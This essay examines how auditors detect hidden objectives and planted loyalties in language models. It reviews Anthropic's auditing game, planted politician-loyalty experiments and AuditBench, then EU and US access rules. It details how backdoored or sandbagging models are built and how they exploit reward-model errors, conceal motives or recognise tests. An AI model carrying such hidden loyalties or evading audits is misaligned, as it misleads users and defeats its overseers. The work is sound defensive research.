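Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind contest in which four teams tried to work out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers had given it a hidden objective, which was to please reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. The test model had information about 52 invented reward-model errors, such as giving high marks to any recipe that includes chocolate. It exploited those errors and did not disclose why. The auditors' task was similar to finding a hidden loyalty to a person or a state, because they had to connect many small oddities to one hidden beneficiary.

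After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams could examine the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only query the model and failed. On the fastest team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the decisive training documents, which described the reward models' errors and made up a very small part of the data.

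Anthropic concludes that access to the training data was crucial. That may be right, but the winning teams received the weights and the data together, so the contest can't separate their effects. The teams also had different members. When Anthropic posted the work on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that the query-only team was as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their rules.

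A follow-up experiment showed that the fastest team could have done one step of its audit, finding the decisive documents, with the training data alone. The team had used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active when the model read a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". The researchers later used the same sentence as the query in an ordinary semantic search of the training data, without the model, and found those documents equally well.

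But when the researchers searched the data using a recipe for a chocolate omelette, they found only more recipes. The sparse autoencoder was more useful here. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward-model errors, and by switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. So the data search helped when someone already had a general suspicion, while examining the model's internals helped explain a single strange answer. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties could easily be in either position, with a list of suspects but no evidence, or with a briefing that is oddly kind to one minister and no idea why.

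Querying the model also produced some clues. When auditors wrote the start of a supposedly private note, the model sometimes continued it with a reminder not to mention reward models. When asked, it rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. A better query-only team might have followed up hints like these.

A real audit would be harder in several ways. The teams knew something was wrong with the model, and none examined a clean one, so the contest did not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Anthropic warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers added that the way they built the model might make it more likely to reveal its secret. Given an empty prompt, it mentioned the reward-model errors in 2.4%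 of the texts it wrote, and the researcher would expect a rate near zero from a more realistic model. A reader raised a worse case, in which a model learns a behaviour through trial and error and no document mentions it.

### A planted loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested an actual loyalty. Their main models have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and each encourages users to take extreme, harmful action on behalf of one politician if they already seem inclined to. The auditor could only query the models, and Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditor knew. They applied five techniques: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled private notes, plain text continuation and letting the model write the user's messages. They ran ten handwritten prompts three times each for every technique, which gives 30 answers per technique and 150 for each cell of this table.

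| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

When the auditor knew only the principal, the highest rate for any single technique was 17% (five answers out of 30), reached by asking the middle-sized model direct questions. With samples this small, a technique that scores zero out of 30 could still have a true rate of up to about 11%. The differences between the three model sizes could also be chance.

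Knowing the principal's name helped auditors, but knowing the activation condition didn't. One likely reason is that most of the techniques involve asking the model to confess instead of recreating the situation that activates the loyalty, and a question that includes the right name gives the model something specific to confirm. The condition was also hard to meet because it included some evidence that the conversation was real and not a researcher's probe, which a question about secret loyalties doesn't provide.

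These are verified detections. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 after reading them. Under this sort of pressure, models often confess to secret loyalties they don't have. Lamerton and Roger could recognize the false confessions because they knew which loyalty had been planted. A real auditor wouldn't know, and would have to treat all 106 answers as leads. The zero false alarms they report for the three untouched models are also less reassuring than they look, because answers were checked against the planted loyalty, and an untouched model could hardly have described it in the right detail except by luck.

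They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, and ran it 20 times for each model at each level of knowledge about the loyalty. In the three main models, Petri brought out loyal behaviour only when it was given both the principal and the condition, and then in 40% to 50% of the audits. But the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, against 40% for the version with the hidden loyalty, perhaps because a small model goes along with an extremist whoever the extremist supports. An auditor without the earlier version might have accused the wrong model.

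Swapping the principal is the other way to guard against this. Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor full knowledge of the middle-sized model's loyalty, then repeated the tests with four other politicians in place of the real one. With 50 answers for each politician, the five fixed techniques found loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the true principal and 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores separated the true principal from the others on three of four measures. When the auditor knew the principal but not the condition, the swap made no meaningful difference. So the swap can confirm a suspicion when the auditor already knows almost all the details of the loyalty, but there is no sign yet that it can help an auditor form one.

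The choice of names to swap in also matters. One variant of the middle-sized model was less exact in its loyalty and responded to other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations. The rate ranged from none of 11 conversations for one politician to 9 of 17 for another, and was high for those who resembled the principal politically. An auditor who compared the principal only with close allies could easily have missed the contrast.

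An auditor could, in principle, try every plausible principal with every plausible condition. Fifty principals, forty conditions and twenty conversations for each pair come to 40,000 conversations, which a government or a large developer could pay for, so Lamerton and Roger seem too pessimistic when they call this computationally prohibitive. The main difficulty is that nobody can list all the plausible conditions.

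Their review of training data did not require a name. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and told it nothing about loyalties. They did this for three datasets with different shares of planted examples.

| Share of planted examples | Conversations rated 5 | Planted ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
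| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

On models built from the same three datasets, the query techniques found the loyalty in at most 3% of answers, even when the auditor knew the principal. This is the most direct comparison between two levels of access in any of these studies, and reviewing the data clearly worked better than querying the models.

The result is still weak in absolute terms. A random hundred conversations from the first set should contain about twelve planted ones, so the reviewer gave its top rating to fewer than half of the planted conversations. It also gave that rating to roughly 2% of the innocent ones, which would mean about 20,000 false leads in a set of a million conversations. The planted examples were also blatant, since they showed an assistant encouraging extremism. Slightly generous summaries of one company's bids would probably get a rating of 1. Lamerton and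 Roger expect that a more sophisticated attacker could get planted data past such a review.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human auditors, which made it possible to repeat the audit thousands of times. Its 56 test models are all based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Each of 14 hidden behaviours appears in four versions, which differ in how well they resist an audit. One behaviour is a loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Another comes close to a loyalty, because the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The rest range from flattery to invented citations.

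The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefills, text continuation or model-written user messages, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
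| Results of a standard Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Prefills, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Model-written user messages, with a second AI writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Text continuation, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only query access, and they use the same techniques that added nothing when the agent had to write its own prompts. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never used it. The gain came from a second AI that wrote 20 or 100 different prompts at a time and returned all the answers. Lamerton and Roger also tried all three techniques, but with only ten handwritten prompts for each, so a more persistent auditor with the same access might have found something where they scored zero.

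When the agent simply talked to the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, it rarely noticed anything, and none of the internal tools helped. When a second AI had the model write many user messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as an Anthropic employee, saw the model's tone change, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four versions. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for auditing hidden loyalties, because the agent learned the activation condition from the model itself, without knowing the beneficiary in advance.

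The five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders, did worse than the best query tools on every version. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest version, made almost no difference on another, and lowered it by three to four percentage points on the two most resistant. They sometimes helped a lot with a single behaviour. For a model that argues against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the query tools raised them to 15.

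The experiment compared well-developed query tools with a small, rather awkward selection of internal ones, so it doesn't quite show that querying a model works better than examining its internals. Three of the five internal tools gave the agent a fixed report on the model's activity during 50 general questions, which the agent couldn't choose. A loyalty to Russia may leave no trace in such a report if none of the questions concerns foreign policy. In Anthropic's contest, the sparse autoencoder was most useful when researchers could apply it to one suspicious answer. The agent also lacked several of the methods that Casper and colleagues consider the main advantages of white-box access, such as retraining a copy or calculating which inputs set off a behaviour. It saw no training data and no earlier version of the model.

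Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator agent often ignored useful tools, followed false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Steering the models towards honesty made the audits worse because the models reported faults they didn't have, and the agent accepted those reports as true.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out the Russian loyalty. The overall success rates mostly reflect other behaviours, some of which, such as flattery, appear in nearly every answer. The researchers also used some versions of the loyalty model to refine their tools, which may have inflated the results for that model. Average success fell as the models became more resistant, from 51.3% on the easiest version to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool added more than about two percentage points. The collection contains no models without hidden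 behaviours, and an agent may make ten guesses without being penalised for nine false accusations.

### How the case against black-box audits has held up

In January 2024, before any of these experiments, Casper and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee anything about a model from a finite number of queries without further assumptions, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Auditors therefore test whatever occurs to them, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them. Casper and colleagues proposed giving auditors access to the model's internals and to the record of its development.

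The main claim has held up well. Auditors who could only query the model failed in Anthropic's contest, and they failed in Lamerton and Roger's tests unless they knew the principal. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, they also failed in a contest about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes that contest, which had ten test models and one auditing team. The contest offers little evidence that access to a model's internals helps, because the researchers tried several of the most promising internal methods only after the team had learned the answers.

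The evidence for the wider access that Casper and colleagues recommend is more mixed. The best evidence so far supports access to training data, which they class as outside-the-box access and discuss much less than access to internals. The evidence for internals consists of the single omelette example and modest gains on models that were easy to audit. These results don't refute Casper and colleagues, who described methods for interpreting internals as imperfect and still developing, and expected black-box and white-box methods to complement each other. But citing their title as proof that inspecting a model's weights will expose a hidden loyalty overstates what the experiments show.

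*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, which carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access and shows how the system behaves in practice. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. Black-box access shows only how the system responds to the questions the auditor asks, so the audit will miss a narrow loyalty that appears only in response to other questions.

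Queries alone can be almost enough to audit a system with few possible inputs. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an auditor of small models that predict how stroke patients will fare from 25 facts about each patient. With queries alone, it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance, although most of those that failed described real but small effects. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to expect, and a simple script they wrote found all 24 planted flaws. Knowing what to look for helped enormously, as it did with the politician's name. But a language model accepts any text, so nobody can explore its behaviour as thoroughly as that of a model with 25 inputs.

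### From test models to frontier models

The largest test model whose size is public has 70 billion weights, and none of these studies planted a behaviour in a frontier model of 2026. Lamerton and Roger saw no clear trend across models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, but their samples were too small to reveal one, so their results give no basis for extrapolating to larger models.

The test models differ from real cases in ways that make them easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a narrow, explicit change like theirs leaves readable traces inside a model, while a behaviour that emerges more diffusely might not. Some of their models also had an accidental fault at first and went on to write the user's next message, in up to two thirds of answers. They corrected this and repeated every experiment, but an auditor in any such exercise may be detecting mistakes made in building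 the model instead of the planted behaviour. A state intelligence service would presumably take more care to avoid such mistakes. A frontier model may also be better at recognising a test.

Other differences favour the auditor. Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty in only about 70% of prepared conversations, and less often in Petri's. A principal who wanted dependable service would need a model that acted on its loyalty more often, which would give auditors more evidence. The investigator in AuditBench was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use the same tools much better. Frontier models also usually write out their reasoning, but none of the three studies tested what an auditor could learn from it. The closest they came was having a test model continue a supposedly private note. This gave Anthropic's auditors some hints, but it gave Lamerton and Roger nothing until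 the auditor knew both the principal and the condition.

The detection rates are not reliable estimates for frontier models. AuditBench's 58%, for example, is not the chance of finding a loyalty in a commercial product. Failures carry over somewhat better than successes, because if a method misses a crude loyalty in a small model, there is no reason to trust it to find a subtle one in a large model. Detection should still depend on the activation condition in frontier models, because that dependence follows from what a narrow loyalty is, regardless of the model's size.

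### The least access an auditor should accept

If public queries show that a model treats one name better than others across many matched tests, that can justify an accusation, or at least further investigation. But auditors can use public queries to rule out only broad and fairly obvious loyalties.

The evidence suggests that auditors looking for a narrow loyalty need at least three things: queries without safeguards, an earlier version of the model, and searchable training data. The queries should include prefills, plain text continuation and model-written user messages, because the most successful tools in AuditBench depended on these. Auditors also need permission to run thousands of them. The earlier version helps them avoid accusing a model that is merely compliant. The training data should cover everything the developer added after that version. It has the strongest experimental support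 of the three, but developers will probably be least willing to hand it over.

No study has yet shown that access to the weights helps an auditor who already has good query tools and the data. But with the weights, an auditor can test whether a suspicious concept causes a suspicious answer, which queries can't establish. An auditor who sends questions to a developer's server also has to trust the developer about which model is answering. If the developer or its chief executive is a suspect, that alone should make the weights part of the minimum access.

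The auditor doesn't need to review logs or interview staff until there is a finding to explain, but the developer should preserve the logs from the first day of the audit. Once staff know what the auditor has found, whoever planted the loyalty will know which entries to delete.

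## The legal right to look inside a model

Anyone can test a public chatbot without permission, but an auditor who wants the weights, earlier versions, training data or change logs needs either the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to provide them. In 2026, European and American lawmakers, the White House and developers announced rules or promises about outside scrutiny. Most of these give auditors less access than their titles suggest.

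None of these laws creates both a duty to be audited and a right to see the weights. A company might fulfil a duty to be audited by showing an auditor its written policies. A right to see the weights allows the body that holds it to examine the model itself, but that body may never use it.

| Instrument | Who may audit | Whom it binds | Access | Does it cover a hidden loyalty? | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
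| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Queries, source code and weights; records through a separate power; training data open to dispute | Yes, if it breaches the Act or poses a systemic risk | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators the developer picks | Companies that signed | By agreement with the developer | Not by name | Since August 2025 |
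| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor the developer hires | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | "Reasonably necessary" materials, with no mention of weights or training data | Only indirectly | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations the state designates | No developer | None | Only if a client asks for it | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Auditors | None | Only if another state law requires controls against it | From 1 January 2029 |
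| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Large frontier developers, which must assess and disclose risks | None | No audit | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Six companies, voluntarily | None that an auditor can enforce | Unclear | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Six METR staff | Anthropic, voluntarily | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, with three exclusions | Broad enough to include one | Announced 15 October 2026 |
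| OpenAI's commitment | Embedded outside evaluators | OpenAI, voluntarily | A promise to match Anthropic | Unclear | Promised in September 2026 |

### Europe: a right to the weights, without a regular audit

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official text, allows the Commission's AI Office, which supervises AI models, to evaluate general-purpose models. The Office can do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has already requested don't settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It covers American companies that offer their models in the EU. It probably doesn't cover a version that a developer builds only for an American agency.

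Article 92 itself mentions source code but not weights. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. It lets the Commission request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also request every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

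Two other provisions would help in a search for a hidden loyalty. The Commission can make the company turn off any logging of the Commission's tests, so a suspect inside the company can't study the testers' questions. If the Commission later seeks a fine, the company can't see the case file until it receives the preliminary findings.

The regulation doesn't list training data, but its wording is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that employee-level access includes the data. A developer could answer that Article 92 covers access to the model, and that the data isn't part of it. Article 91 offers another route. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* gives its title as "Power to Request Documentation and Information", so the AI Office could probably use it to get change logs and descriptions of the training data. It is less certain that the Office could get a complete dataset to search.

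The Act doesn't mention hidden loyalties, so the AI Office would have to show that a hidden loyalty creates a systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk, part of which appears in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, includes foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users that quietly favours one politician fits this definition well. A loyalty that activates only in one ministry could severely damage public security, but it is harder to fit under the definition because it doesn't spread.

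The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with any AI provider, and look at their contracts over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission can remove the expert on that basis only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that they don't qualify. These checks concern ties to AI companies and do little about an expert's ties to a European government, which matter if that government is the suspected principal.

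The AI Office doesn't have to evaluate any particular model, and an auditor can't invoke Article 92 on its own. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to providing a routine outside check. Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The Code concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A loyalty that steers users' opinions might count as manipulation, but the developer chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator can't enforce the Code against the developer.

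### Illinois: a regular audit, without a clear right to the weights

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. That month the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees it as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

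The Act requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A developer is large if it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

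The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's main section, most of which concerns a published framework for managing catastrophic risks. To do this, the auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. The auditor's access therefore depends on how the Act defines a catastrophe. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

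Most hidden loyalties would fall outside this definition. A model that tilts procurement advice towards one company might cost taxpayers a billion dollars over ten years, but not in a single incident. The Act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it may not cover some official uses of a model loyal to the president.

The most useful provision for this purpose requires the company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by "internal or external parties". An engineer who secretly trains a loyalty into a model before release has made such a modification. The auditor can therefore reasonably ask how the company controls changes to the weights and request the records that show whether those controls work. A company could also voluntarily add tests for hidden loyalties to its framework. The annual auditor would then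 probably have to check that it ran them, since the Act requires companies to comply with their own frameworks.

The auditor's report must describe the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader could often tell whether anyone examined the weights. The company publishes the report within 30 days, with redactions.

An auditor has little recourse if the company refuses access. Both the Illinois Act and New York's RAISE Act expressly bar private lawsuits, as Wilson Sonsini explains. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois Act, with penalties of $1 million and then $3 million. The audit duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the larger penalty is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue and would not deter a chief executive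 who wanted to hide a planted loyalty.

Employees may be a better source of information than the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, and that covered employees can also use a state hotline. But the Act defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices strange training data may not be covered.

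### California and New York: no right to demand anything

California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to let an auditor in. The enacted text of one, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is more modest than the first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments described in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which need technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, but it expressly leaves developers free to hire one or not. The main incentive to hire one is that, if someone sues over harm from the developer's model, a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

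AB 1405, as enacted, allows only registered auditors to perform a "covered" audit from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit checks the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If no state law requires controls against hidden loyalties, an audit for such loyalties probably isn't covered, and the auditor doesn't need to register.

The independence rules for covered audits are sensible but leave a gap. An auditing firm can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. After 12 months it probably can, so an engineer who planted a loyalty two years ago could be on the team that looks for it.

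New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to assess and disclose risks but, as Davis Wright Tremaine note, it doesn't require an independent audit and has no whistleblower provisions. The Act offers auditors little beyond disclosures they can check for any mention of hidden loyalties.

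### Voluntary promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but an overseer chosen by the president is poorly placed to find a model's hidden loyalty to him.

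Anthropic has gone considerably further, announcing on 15 October 2026 that six employees of the nonprofit METR now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exclusions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic withheld.

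This is the most access that any outside auditor in the table has without working for a government. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic also accepts that evaluators need to know how it trained its models as well as what the models do, which is information an auditor needs when looking for a hidden loyalty.

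The exclusions would still hamper such an audit. Without customer data, METR can't look for bias in real conversations, where a model that recognises tests would be most likely to show a hidden loyalty. If the company's lawyers had investigated an executive, their notes would probably be privileged and so excluded.

Other evaluators get much less access. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and so far METR is the only evaluator in the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties shouldn't accept the lowest tier, because the company could suppress a finding.

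Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is too generous to Anthropic, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they have legal authority to question it. Reuters reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he thinks six people are too few to audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but six people could do a lot if they investigated only whether one model had a hidden loyalty.

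OpenAI has promised to introduce a similar arrangement, but auditors cannot examine anything under it until the company signs terms and gives them access.

### One case: loyalty to the chief executive

Suppose a nonprofit asks an American developer's model to summarize the same news story hundreds of times, changing only the name of the executive in it. The summaries are kinder when the story names the developer's own chief executive. The nonprofit asks for the weights, the training data and the change logs to find out what causes the difference and whether someone planted it, but the chief executive refuses. The company offers the model in Europe and is large enough for all the American laws to apply.

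**In Europe**, the nonprofit can't demand anything itself. It can take its results to the Commission's scientific panel, whose formal alert can prompt an evaluation, or apply to become one of the Commission's experts. If the AI Office decides that the loyalty may pose a systemic risk, the Commission can demand the weights and have its experts run their tests with logging switched off. The AI Office can use Article 91 to ask for the change logs, but may have to argue for the full training data. The company risks a fine if it refuses access. Under a recital quoted by SpringLex (2024), enforcement can also include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

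The chief executive would know about the request from the start, because Article 92 makes the people who legally represent a company responsible for providing access, and a chief executive is normally one of them. Switching off the logging hides the tests, but somebody could still edit the records between the request and the deadline. The AI Office should therefore ask for the change logs first, with a very short deadline, and for the weights afterwards.

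**In Illinois**, the nonprofit has no rights before 2028, and after that only if the company hires it as the annual auditor. It would then have a good case for seeing the records of who changed unreleased weights. The company could reply that the chief executive authorised the change, so it wasn't an unauthorised modification. That would be an embarrassing admission of who was responsible, but it might be legally sound. The nonprofit would have more trouble getting the weights and the training data. It would have to show that it couldn't judge the company's compliance without them. That would be hard, because favourable summaries of one executive fall far short of a catastrophic risk.

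**In California and New York**, it can't demand the weights or the records. If the company chose to buy an audit after 2029 and AB 1405 covered it, the auditor would have to state any material gaps in access in its report. But the auditor would deliver the report to the company, which the suspect runs in this case, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

If the company signed the **White House accord**, the nonprofit can remind it of its promise and write to the board committee. The committee has no legal duty to the nonprofit, but it is worth trying because directors can sometimes overrule a chief executive.

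If METR were auditing Anthropic, it could ask staff, who would have permission to answer, for the training records. Anthropic's three exclusions don't mention weights, but an auditor who can examine the weights freely can learn much of the architecture, so Anthropic would probably offer tools that keep it hidden. If Anthropic refused a request, METR could publish that fact, but no statute would compel Anthropic to reconsider. Any other nonprofit would first have to persuade Anthropic to give it access. An auditor at OpenAI could only appeal to the company's promise.

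As of late 2026, only the European Commission can compel a developer to hand over weights for an audit of hidden loyalties. An independent auditor with good evidence against an American chief executive must persuade either the Commission to demand the weights or the company to share them.

### Objections from developers

The developers' most serious objection concerns trade secrets. Shortly before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. Training data, for example, is commercially valuable and is also the most likely place to find evidence of a planted loyalty.

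But this is a better reason to control what auditors take away than to limit what they see. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on-site and forbid copying. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols throughout their appointment. Redactions are more troubling, because a company could use them to protect a suspect. Illinois makes the developer justify each redaction, while METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. METR's approach is the better safeguard, because the person judging the redaction has seen the hidden text and doesn't work for the suspect.

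Cost is a weak objection to auditing the companies these laws cover. A $5 million audit in Illinois would take less than 1% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company required to have one. Cost is a fairer objection from small developers, but Illinois exempts them.

Business groups have also objected that auditors lack proper standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records that industry associations, including TechCA, opposed an early version of the bill. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying that nobody has objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

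Bennett's concern is valid for hidden loyalties. No method for finding them is yet as reliable as the established methods accountants use to check a balance sheet, so a registration number could make a poor audit look trustworthy. The final version of AB 1405 partly addresses her concern by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards where these exist and to disclose what they couldn't assess.

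A developer that operates in several places may also face several audits of the same model. Illinois lets a company satisfy its requirements by complying with a federal law that includes an equivalent audit, once the state has designated that law. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, as far as practicable, reports that a company obtained for similar requirements elsewhere. Two members of Congress have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act", which, according to DLA Piper, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers.

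Accepting one audit report in several jurisdictions is reasonable for paperwork, such as whether a company has a security policy, but risky for hidden loyalties. If a federally licensed audit replaced all the state ones, every auditor would depend on a licence from the executive branch, so a model's loyalty to the president could go unexamined everywhere. A better way to save money would be to share the records and test results and let a second auditor draw its own conclusions.

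### Getting access by contract

Most auditors outside government are more likely to get access to the weights through a contract than through any of these laws. A federal agency or a large company has the most leverage just before it buys a model, and can make the purchase conditional on an audit. The contract should individually name the weights, an earlier version of the model, the training data and the change logs. A phrase like "reasonably necessary materials" is likely to lead to the same argument that auditors will have in Illinois.

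On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The contract should include these terms too. Private interviews matter most when the suspect is an executive, because few engineers will accuse their employer in front of a manager.

For a hidden-loyalty audit, the contract should also require the developer to preserve its logs from the day it signs and to assign the auditor's requests to a director who doesn't answer to the chief executive. The auditor should be free to tell the buyer if the developer refuses a request, so that the buyer can cancel the purchase.

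## Giving access without losing control of the model

A developer that has promised an auditor its weights, training data and logs still has to decide where the auditor will work, whose computer they will use and who can watch them. Those decisions affect how much the developer could lose and whether the auditor can trust what they see.

### What each side could lose

Developers worry most about theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who can see a model's internal activity and its gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) could reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including weights, without copying the file. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary query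 access can be used to extract training data or to "distil" a model, which means training a copy on the original's answers.

Developers also want to protect their methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen. An auditor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas between them. User data is a separate problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and divorces, and privacy law limits who may read those conversations.

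An auditor with permission to retrain the model could plant a hidden loyalty of their own, so they should work on a copy that is never deployed.

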